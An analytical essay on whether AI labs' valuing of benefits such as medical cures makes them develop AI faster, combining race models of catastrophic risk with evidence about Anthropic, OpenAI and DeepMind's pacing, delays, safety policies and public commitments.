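The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, thinks the world might well fail to restart AI development after a pause. On this account, AI progress has only two drivers, better chips and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum, because each success attracts the money for the next attempt and investors are easily scared off. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", in which funding dries up, and leave better chips as the only source of progress. wolajacy concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

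Taken at face value, this describes more a long delay than a permanent halt. If computing power for the largest models doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. If it doubled only every two years, roughly the traditional pace of improvement in chips, the same growth would take nearly seven years, and a hundredfold increase about 13. AI research has already recovered from funding slumps in the 1970s and the late 1980s. For a halt to be permanent, something else, most likely politics, would have to keep blocking progress.

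A long delay would still do serious harm. If AI could prevent every death, ten years without it would mean about 620 million deaths, equivalent to 7.5 percentage points of extinction risk for people now alive. Grace calls the stakes of overregulation minuscule by comparison. That is fair if a halt would remove most of a 50 percent risk, but wrong if the risk was 3 percent to begin with, at least for someone who counts only people alive today.

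Continuing AI development may also be hard to undo. *Stop AI now* argues that stopping gets harder every day, as companies grow richer, chips and data centers multiply, and more of society depends on AI. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, from mid-2026, Grace adds that nobody can stop the industry at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, and that building the mechanisms for one pause would make the next one easier. The second claim contradicts Bostrom's worry that an early pause would use up people's willingness to try again. Her readers were divided. One pointed to COVID, after which opposition to public health measures had years to organize. Another gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

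Past halts offer some evidence about whether a halt to AI development would be temporary. Biologists suspended certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. But that pause was narrow, and a small community of scientists ran it, so it may be a poor guide to a worldwide halt in a huge industry. One of Grace's readers offers nuclear power as a warning that a halt may not end so readily. Teslo blames nuclear power's unpopularity on images of bombs and poisoned landscapes that outweighed its benefits in people's minds, and she cites a poll in which Americans were even more hostile to new data centers than to new nuclear plants. If that hostility persists, a halt to AI development could last longer than the reasons for it.

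Comparing many halted technologies would give better evidence of whether those whose halts had written conditions for ending came back sooner. It would also help to know how much of AI's progress came from spending. If most of it did, as wolajacy claims, a halt that frightened investors away would be slow to reverse. If better algorithms explain a large share, a restarted industry could pick up near where it left off, because the algorithms would still exist. Investors' response to a delay of several months at a leading lab would test the claim about momentum directly. A six-week delay may be too short to show much.

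## Whether valuing the benefits makes a lab go faster

Unless governments impose a pace, each lab sets its own, and the pace it chooses depends on what it wants. A lab that wants only money tries to make its profit, π (pi), as large as possible. A lab that also cares about its users tries to maximize

V = π + θ · CS,

where CS is consumer surplus and θ is its weight. A pure profit-seeker has a θ of zero.

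In the standard model of quantity competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm with a positive θ produces more than a firm that only maximizes profit. Both count the revenue they lose when an extra unit lowers the price of their other units, but the firm with a positive θ also counts part of what buyers save.

If development is safe, it follows fairly easily that such a firm would also develop its products faster. This is harder to conclude if the next step might destroy everything the firm has built.

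### How much larger the prize becomes

Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the value they create. At that rate, a lab earns $2.20 of every $100 of value it creates, and other people, treated here as its users, gain the remaining $97.80. A lab that gives users' gains a weight θ of 0.1 values the $100 at $11.98 ($2.20 plus $9.78), about 5.4 times as much as a profit-seeker would. With a θ of 1, it counts the full $100, about 45 times as much as a profit-seeker.

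Suppose a new model will create $10 billion of value a month, and a lab could finish it a month sooner by renting more chips. A lab that cared only about profit would pay up to $220 million to do so. A lab with a θ of 0.1 would pay up to about $1.2 billion, and one with a θ of 1 would pay up to $10 billion, if its investors would accept the loss.

These factors depend heavily on the 2.2 percent. If labs kept 5 percent of the value, as Philipson and Jena estimated for the makers of HIV drugs, the factors would be 2.9 and 20. If labs kept half, the factors would be 1.1 and 2.

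Competition also shrinks these multiples. When a rival is three months behind with a similar model, a lab that finishes first gives users only three extra months of benefit, because they would have had the rival's model anyway. But the lab's own reward for being first may last much longer. If the winner earned $220 million a month for three years and the loser earned nothing, winning would bring the lab $7.9 billion in profit and give users about $29 billion in earlier benefits. Winning would then be worth about 1.4 times as much to the lab as the profit alone if θ were 0.1, and 4.7 times as much if θ were 1. Caring about users still favors speed, but by much less than the earlier multiples of 5.4 and 45.

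### What danger does to the comparison

A lab that risks catastrophe also risks the benefits it hopes to bring. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of catastrophe at any moment stays level or rises as the leading firm advances, and a catastrophe reduces both firms' profits to zero forever. The model assumes that only development is dangerous, so if both firms stop, the risk disappears and the firms keep earning money from what they have already built.

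They start with a firm whose rival is standing still. If it stops now, it earns π a year forever. If it continues for a short time dt, its own progress raises all its future profits by a share (π′/π) · dt, where π′ is the yearly increase in profit. It also has a probability λ · dt of losing them all. It should therefore keep going as long as

π′/π > λ.

A firm will accept a hazard of 10 percent a year if its profit grows by 20 percent a year, but not if its profit grows by 5 percent. The discount rate makes no difference because the firm is comparing a gain and a loss in the same stream of future profits.

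Fudenberg and Koh apply this test only to profit. Replacing π with V, which goes beyond their paper, gives a test for a lab that cares about its users. It should continue as long as V′/V is greater than λ, or

(π′ + θ · CS′)/(π + θ · CS) > λ.

The left side averages the growth rates of profit and consumer surplus, weighting each by its contribution to V. Caring about users therefore speeds the lab up only if consumer surplus is growing proportionally faster than profit. If it is growing more slowly, caring about users makes the lab stop sooner.

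The size of the benefits no longer affects when the lab stops. If users always gained 44 times as much as the lab earned, then with θ = 1, V would be 45 times profit at every date but would grow at the same rate as profit. The lab would have 45 times as much to gain by continuing and 45 times as much to lose, so it would stop at the same point as a lab that sought only profit.

Suppose the growth rates differ, a lab earns $2 billion a year, its users gain $100 billion, θ is 0.5 and the hazard rate is 10 percent a year. V is then 2 + 0.5 · 100 = 52.

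| Profit grows by | Consumer surplus grows by | V grows by | Profit-seeker | Lab that cares about users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5.6% | Continues | Stops |
| 5% | 30% | 29% | Stops | Continues |

When profit grows by 20 percent and consumer surplus by 5 percent, V rises by 0.4 + 2.5 = 2.9, or only 5.6 percent of 52. Profits alone would justify the risk, but the lab would endanger a large existing benefit to users for a small improvement. When consumer surplus grows by 30 percent, V rises by 15.1, or 29 percent, and the lab continues after a profit-seeker would stop.

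Consumer surplus, though, covers little of what a catastrophe would destroy. Let L be the yearly value the lab puts on everything else, such as people's families and homes. Faster development does not increase L but does put it at risk, so the test becomes

V′/(V + L) > λ.

If L is 200, the lab whose consumer surplus grows by 30 percent gets 15.1/252, or 6 percent, so it stops. Any L above 99 would change its decision. A profit-seeking lab can also have an L, since its owners presumably want to stay alive. If profit grows by 20 percent, an L above 2 would stop that lab too.

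A large weight on benefits justifies moving faster here only if the lab gives less weight to the matching harms. With θ raised to 1 and L still at 200, the figure rises to almost exactly 10 percent, so a slightly larger θ would make the lab continue. But this change doubles the weight on what users gain without changing the weight on what everyone loses. If the lab doubled both, L would be 400 and the figure would stay at 6 percent.

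That conclusion depends on L being large compared with the consumer surplus from AI, as it surely is today. If AI came to provide most of what makes life long and good, that surplus could exceed L, and its rapid growth would again be a strong reason to continue. The important part of a forecast like Amodei's for a lab is therefore how much the next step would add to what people already have, and how soon.

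### Why profit may grow faster than the benefit to users

One of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples suggests that consumer surplus need not grow faster than profit. Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − b(q₁ + q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts they sell. As a firm's technology improves, its cost per unit, c, falls at a rate δ. When the two firms are equally advanced, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at the rate 4δc/(a − c).

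Fudenberg and Koh do not calculate consumer surplus, but it can be derived from their assumptions. Total sales are 2(a − c)/(3b), and one firm's progress raises them at the rate δc/(3b), which is a proportional growth rate of δc/(2(a − c)). Consumer surplus depends on the square of total sales, so it grows twice as fast, at δc/(a − c). That is a quarter of the growth rate of the firm's profit. Profit grows faster because a firm that cuts its costs takes customers from its rival as well as increasing total sales, and the customers it takes add to its profit but gain very little themselves.

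In this market, caring about users makes a firm stop sooner. The table uses the numbers from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which a is 5, the cost starts at 1, δ is 1 and the hazard rate is fixed at 0.5.

| Weight on consumer surplus (θ) | Growth of V at the start | Firm stops once its cost has fallen by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% (it never starts) |

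The hazard rate in this example is very high, so the stopping points mean little, but the reason behind them probably applies more widely. Whenever a new model mostly wins customers from a rival with a similar product, its maker's profit grows faster than its users' benefit.

Other kinds of progress have the opposite effect. In a price war, nearly all the value of a better model might go to users, leaving labs' profits flat. Or a model might reveal how a disease works, and hundreds of companies that had never paid the lab might use the discovery to make drugs. A lab that cared about patients would accept more risk for such a discovery than a profit-seeker would. If a lab leader wants to hurry because of cures, the argument for hurrying is strongest for work that leads to cures, and much weaker for a model that writes code slightly better than a competitor's.

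### If stopping does not remove the danger

Fudenberg and Koh's main model assumes that the danger ends when development does. But a finished model might keep causing danger for as long as people use it. They briefly consider this possibility, in which a firm that stops still faces whatever hazard it has already created. It then continues as long as its profit grows faster than

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the yearly increase in the hazard rate and r is the discount rate. A firm in this position responds to how quickly the danger is growing. If the hazard is severe but constant, λ′ is zero, and no amount of danger will make a firm with growing profits stop.

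The test also applies to a lab that cares about users if V again replaces profit. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent and the hazard rate is 10 percent, rising by one percentage point a year. The threshold for growth in V is then 0.01/0.13, or 7.7 percent, so a lab whose V grows by 5.6 percent would stop. If the hazard rate were already 20 percent and rising at the same pace, the threshold would fall to 4.3 percent and the lab would continue.

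Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. The more likely a lab thinks it is that existing models will ruin everything, the less future it expects to have, and the less a little extra danger matters to it. The effect applies to a lab that cares about the whole world as much as to one that cares only about profit, since both expect to lose what they value. It would not apply if the lab could make existing models safer or withdraw them, because it would then have a future worth protecting.

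### When a rival will build it anyway

It is optimistic to assume that a rival will stand still. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, if each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival were standing still. Each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing forever, because the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is irrational and will never stop, every possible outcome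 is a race that ends in disaster.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe may not deter players who are already racing. He assumes two equal players and a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. Deploying AGI costs I. With probability p the AGI is safe and the leader wins a prize W; otherwise both players suffer a loss D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the two can expect

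- Leader: pW − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. The player prefers to lead whenever W is greater than I/p, however bad D is.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A player would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because competition pushes players to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the loss from a catastrophe doubled to 200, the region would extend from 12.5 to 62.5.

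Tan leaves users out, but they are simple to add if they would gain about the same whichever player deployed a safe AGI. Let U be the value a lab gives to those gains. This adds pU to both payoffs, so it cancels out just as the catastrophe does. Caring about cures doesn't make a lab keener to deploy first, because patients would receive the cures either way. It does affect whether the lab thinks AGI is worth deploying at all. If U were 20, deployment would have a positive expected value once the prize passed 17.5 instead of 37.5, so a lab that was already racing would view the race more favorably.

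The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan compares leading now with letting the rival lead now. If the rival would also wait, waiting would give safety research more time, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before a race has begun and can sustain cooperation if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. His argument therefore fits best when a lab is convinced that its rival is about to deploy. Such a lab might also want to go first because it thinks its own system would be safer, but that is a separate motive from wanting users to have the benefits.

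Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to race. In the example, if the follower received 40 percent of it, neither player would rush to lead unless the prize was large enough to justify the danger to both players combined. Tan also considers making the leader put up a deposit that it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss in the catastrophe, which he admits no company or country could afford.

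Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that isn't limited to two players. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

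For example, suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 200, and otherwise the winner gains 100. The winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20, while a firm that stays out can expect −80 if another firm builds AGI. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the winner.

A lab's speed is therefore poor evidence of how much it values the benefits. A company could believe that AGI will do more harm than good and still build it as fast as it can. According to UChicago Harris, the model helps explain why some AI leaders call for stronger regulation while investing billions of dollars in development, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them. In the model, if one firm convincingly commits itself to caution, its competitors should respond by slowing down.

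### How caring about users could slow a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong the competitive pressure might be. In his main scenario, three labs race through the same 18-month period as the single lab in his *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates added together) by at least 8.3 percentage points. This threshold has three parts:

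- 0.25 points because the lab discounts later rewards.
- 0.5 points because it counts only its own third of the danger.
- 7.5 points because an earlier arrival improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

If a common rule set one pace for all three labs to maximize their joint payoff, only the first 0.25 points would remain. The labs would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent. The 7.5 points rest on an assumption rather than a measurement, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the speed he had assumed for racing labs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains less than half of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two ways of calculating its share.

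Gan leaves consumer surplus out of the labs' aims, but his results show what including it might do. In the main scenario, half of what the three labs stand to gain is the prize for winning, and they keep the other half whoever wins. If each lab also valued its users' gains at twice the value it is sure to keep, and expected those gains whoever won, the prize would be only a quarter of what was at stake.

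Gan's calculations for a prize of that relative size show a much slower race. The labs devote about 8 percent of their computing power to capability research instead of 50 percent, development takes about 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. Caring about users slows these labs because a catastrophe would destroy more of what they value, while winning would bring them no more than before.

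Concern for people who will die waiting has a small effect in the opposite direction. About 0.06 percent of the world's people die each month. If a lab counted each month of delay as a loss of 0.06 percent of everything at stake, its threshold would rise by about 0.2 points (three times 0.06, because each lab counts only a third of the danger). By comparison, reducing the prize to a quarter of the stakes lowers the threshold by 3.75 points.

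This result would reverse if the lab believed that users would benefit only if it won, because caring about users would then make it race harder. The lab might believe this if it expected a rival to keep cures for the rich, for example, or to use its AI mainly for weapons. The effect of valuing the benefits therefore depends heavily on whether lab leaders think the benefits will come from AI in general or from their own company.

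Caring about customers also affects how a lab divides its chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research hurts customers by delaying both better models and the release of chips when development is finished. If customers could immediately use most of the released chips, they are better off giving up some service now than waiting.

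In Gan's main scenario, slowing capability research as well is better if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of the computing power after development ends. Whether slowing is better also depends on how much computing power research uses to begin with. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. At that level, customers lose less from slower research than from cuts to their service, even if they could use every chip that research later freed. A lab like that could care a great deal about its customers and still choose to slow down.

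### Can a lab that cares protect people from its rivals?

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or hold back to learn from a rival's experiments for free. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

A lab that cares about the public might want to move quickly to offer a safe alternative if rivals are going to release dangerous products. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Joshua Gans (2025) finds that an organization set up by funders of safe AGI could not minimize the harm from unrestricted products released by for-profit firms. He finds this even under assumptions that should favor a safe alternative: the risks of AGI are real, safe AGI products are possible, and some funders will pay for them even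 if this does not maximize profits.

Once both kinds of product are on the market, the safe organization can keep people from using the unrestricted one only at a prohibitive financial cost. For instance, it might have to offer a restricted product so cheaply that hardly anyone wanted the unrestricted one, and keep paying for this indefinitely. Because that is too expensive, the organization does not head off the for-profit firms before they develop their AGI. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, concluded more strongly that the organization has neither the incentive nor the ability to limit use of the unrestricted products.

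Gans's result weakens the case for racing to crowd out a dangerous competitor. It matters less for a lab that hopes to influence the rules, since a law against unrestricted products would keep them off the market, which the lab cannot afford to do by competing. Such a lab might still need to stay near the frontier for governments to listen to it. But it would then be hurrying to gain influence, and it could have the same reason to hurry even if it didn't expect AI to cure any diseases.

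## Whether labs act on the belief

A lab might move fast because it wants cures, money, first place or a say in the rules, and its speed alone does not show which. Based on the race models, a lab that cares about users may even move more slowly than one that does not. To find out what sets a lab's pace, an outsider has to look for conduct that is much more likely under one motive than under the others.

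Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that benefits and profit are equally likely to be a lab's main motive. A lab motivated by benefits might be 90 percent likely to publish a hopeful essay about curing cancer, and a lab motivated by profit 80 percent likely. Reading such an essay should raise the outsider's estimate that the lab is motivated by benefits from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If the first lab would be 60 percent likely to give away a valuable drug discovery and the second 10 percent likely, seeing a lab do so should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 86 percent.

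The table gives a rough idea of what a lab would do if one motive outweighed the rest.

| | Benefits | Profit | Winning | Getting a safer lab in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for medicine | A large share, even at a loss | As much as pays | Little | Little, unless it funds other work |
| Research results | Shares whatever speeds up cures | Keeps what rivals could sell | Keeps what rivals could use | Shares safety methods, keeps the rest |
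| A rival's cure | Welcomes it | Minds if it loses customers | Minds | Welcomes it, unless it strengthens a careless rival |
| Growing danger | Slows down if waiting saves more lives than it costs | Slows down if an accident would cost more than a delay | Slows down only if rivals do | Slows down as far as its lead allows |

Real labs have mixed motives, and a founder, an investor and an engineer at the same company may each have a different one.

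### Money for medicine

Anthropic does applied biomedical research and gives scientific institutions discounts on Claude, its AI model. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this work stays inside the company because it has for-profit value as well as public benefit. The for-profit value makes the research weak evidence of motive, since a company that wanted only money would do some of it too.

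In the same announcement, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, which would make a 5 percent stake worth nearly $90 billion. A firm with no interest in the public would hardly give up that much for its reputation. However, the fund's main example of a problem to address is the harm AI could do to workers, and its examples do not include disease.

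The fund also gives people who care about its causes a reason to want Anthropic to grow. The board may add 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose by 50 percent, the fund's stake could go from 5 to 7 percent and would then be worth 2.1 times as much.

OpenAI announced a larger commitment to health in October 2025. Its nonprofit foundation, which then held about 26 percent of the company, promised $25 billion toward curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Like Anthropic's fund, the foundation holds most of its wealth in shares of its lab, so it can give more if the lab does well.

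Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs as a business. In 2024 it signed agreements with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis worth about $80 million up front and up to nearly $3 billion if the work succeeds, and in 2025 it raised $600 million. Hassabis could have chosen an easier way to make money, so his choice of medicine is some evidence of what he cares about, but it is weaker evidence of why DeepMind builds general-purpose models at the pace it does.

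The same difficulty affects all three labs. A lab could hurry to build a model that writes software for purely commercial reasons, and later spend some of the profits on medicine. It would be stronger evidence of the belief if a lab took scarce chips away from its next model and gave them to medical researchers, because that would weaken its competitive position for the sake of finding cures.

### What labs share and what they keep

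In 2022 DeepMind made predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins free to everyone. But when it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website that could not model how proteins bind to most potential drugs, the work that matters most to Isomorphic. It released the code for academic use six months later. DeepMind most likely imposed these limits for profit, although the hope of benefits explains the 2022 release.

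Anthropic's dealings with METR are harder to interpret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". A lab that wanted cures as soon as possible, whoever developed them, would have a reason to share its methods. Both a lab protecting its sales and a lab that feared a faster race would keep them secret.

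No lab has yet had to respond to a rival's cure for a major disease, but there is some evidence of how Amodei regards a rival's lead. A report by The Information, reproduced in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), portrays him as having long feared that Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI. Some people at Anthropic joked that he had "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's nickname. These stories come from insiders, but they suggest that Amodei cares a great deal about who builds powerful AI as well as how soon patients benefit from it.

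### How fast Anthropic is moving

The best outside evidence of any lab's speed is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining employee surveys, figures on computing power and staffing, and performance data for released and unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 people. It concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

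The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Progress that used to take a year would take six months at twice the pace, but nearly nine months at 1.4 times and eleven at 1.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in the trend. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, so customers may be among the last to notice it.

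Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reasoning goes as follows:

- A model's abilities depend on computing power and on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
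- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so the work must rise by a factor of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²).
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the factor may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the result would change considerably if either chips or researchers mattered more than the other.

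If Cotra is roughly right, one of the most important decisions about speed is now whether a lab lets its newest model work on the next one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended filing for its stock listing on November 10, 2026, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

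None of this identifies a motive. A lab would put its best model to work on research whether it wanted cures, profit or victory over its rivals. The stock listing, which raised about $81 billion according to the Associated Press, doesn't identify a motive either, because frontier models are so expensive that even a purely altruistic lab would need investors. The listing may matter more for future conduct, because shareholders can sell if the company slows down. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can legally weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, but it still needs their money.

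### What the slowing shows

In an exchange at Davos in January 2026 that Fudenberg and Koh quote, Hassabis and Amodei both favored a pause if every competitor paused too. Their answers are slight evidence that winning isn't their only motive, since a leader who wanted only to win would want the pause to come when he was ahead. But the condition was so unlikely to be met that neither man risked anything by agreeing.

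Agreement in September also required little of the people who gave it. Within hours of Amodei's first essay on pacing, Altman had endorsed it and Elon Musk had posted "Dario is right." President Trump rejected the idea and then called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, noted three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it. By the end of November, however, OpenAI's leaders said they had slowed work on their next flagship model, which is better evidence of agreement than a post.

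On November 30, Anthropic announced a training delay and a pause on general releases, the clearest case of a lab slowing down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said he would extend the training delay if necessary. The company's 14-day waiting period is only an experiment, but it applies directly to the decision that is so important in Cotra's reasoning.

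A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work, which was a sacrifice for the company. A third expected that an employee would reveal it if the delay were fake. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's records of computing use could find out whether the delay was real by comparing its earlier plans with how it used its chips in December.

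Even if the delay is entirely real, it is small. Lifland and his colleagues expect it to put off dangerous capabilities by two to three days, only 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. If every cure came that much later, and AI would otherwise prevent every death, the delay would mean 340,000 to 510,000 more deaths. For people alive today, that is equivalent to about 0.005 percentage points of extinction risk, or one chance in 20,000. A leader who fully believed in imminent cures could therefore accept the delay for a tiny improvement in safety, so accepting it reveals little about how much he values those cures.

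The delay might hurt Anthropic's sales more than it sets patients back, especially if rivals release better models while Anthropic holds its own back. That would count against profit as the main motive. But a newly listed company could also lose a great deal if a poorly guarded model caused a disaster, so a cautious company seeking profit might also delay the release.

### Why not wait longer?

Amodei's own beliefs seem to justify a much longer delay. He has put the chance that AI turns out extremely badly at 25 percent, and he thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose an extremely bad outcome meant that everyone died, and that AI would otherwise prevent every death. A two-year delay would then lead to as many expected deaths as about 1.1 percentage points of extinction risk. If it cut the risk only from 25 to 20 percent, it would still prevent more than four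 times as many expected deaths as it caused. A person who controlled the pace of the whole industry, held these beliefs and cared mainly about patients would wait.

Amodei controls only Anthropic's pace, and the obvious explanation for why Anthropic hasn't stopped is that other labs would carry on. RogerDearnaley, one of StanislavKrym's readers, gives the example of a lab that thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going right if it moves quickly but only 60 percent if a rival gets there first, in which case the lab shouldn't stop alone.

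Dearnaley's example leaves out how one more strong competitor affects the other labs. If the lab has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 percent, provided that its presence doesn't make anyone more reckless. If the extra competition lowered every lab's chance of success by more than about 7 points, the lab would do more good by leaving. Nobody has measured this effect, and a leader who wants to stay has an incentive to guess that it is smaller than 7 points.

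Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res on LessWrong) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who builds something as dangerous as AI because others would do it worse must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He isn't sure whether building it for that reason is right, or whether being paid billions changes the answer. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether AI could kill all humans.

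Soares's standard is a useful test because a leader who only wanted to win would be content with the race as it is. By that test, Amodei's record is mixed, but better than Soares allows. He has written two essays asking for limits that would bind his own company. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in October, that would have overridden much of what states can do about dangerous AI. One critic thought it would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. A month after the leak, Amodei argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

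### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei's broadest defense is that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, challenged him with a list of nine company actions that seemed to contradict that claim, and Amodei answered with his own list. Mowshowitz reproduces both lists.

Amodei's examples include:

- support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular
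- very strict safeguards against biological weapons
- holding back the model Mythos
- a clash with the Department of War
- support for limits on exports to China, and a refusal to sell to companies based there
- the shares promised to the benefit fund

Calvin's examples include deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. He also objects to the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's promises to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about the risk.

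Amodei replied that the chips and computing deals were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and that the company needed flexibility in its safety policy. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better, including a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". That remark is hard to reconcile with his own view that a lab in second place can set a good example.

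Counting the evidence on each side doesn't show whether labs act on the belief, because most of it fits several motives. Regulation that a lab supports can also burden its smaller competitors, for instance, and export controls hold back Chinese ones. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei points out a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of his examples. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme.

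The safeguards against biological weapons are more revealing than the rest, because they made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research at release. Anthropic gave up some revenue and, for a while, some medical benefit. A lab that put revenue or medical progress first would have been less willing to accept those losses, although fear of lawsuits or a government ban could also explain the decision.

Dropping the promise to stop also matters because such a promise constrains a lab only when it would rather continue, which is when outsiders could learn what it values most. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence in safe AI is a weak substitute. Without a stated test, the company can keep adjusting its beliefs to fit its plans, even in good faith.

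### A belief that pays

A lab leader can sincerely believe in the benefits and also gain from the belief. People who could earn much more elsewhere are more likely to join a company that expects to cure cancer, and investors are more willing to wait for such a company to make a profit. When legislators propose a rule that would slow development, a leader who thinks delay kills patients can oppose it with a clear conscience, and may be more persuasive than a cynic because the belief is sincere.

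Amodei has an unusually good claim to sincerity. He began as a biologist, and he writes that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. He has also turned down at least one chance to advertise the benefits. The Information reported that early in 2026 a director suggested Anthropic improve its image with a campaign about drug discovery and other promising uses of AI, and that Amodei refused on the spot, saying that this time human survival was at stake. During the soccer World Cup that summer, Anthropic ran a commercial that opened with gloomy scenes, including a row of gravestones. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

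But expressing worry in public can also be good for business. Amodei says the responsible practices that attract recruits to Anthropic sometimes attract customers too. The company may therefore gain from expressing both hope and fear, so the hopeful essays and the frightening commercial can't show which one motivates it.

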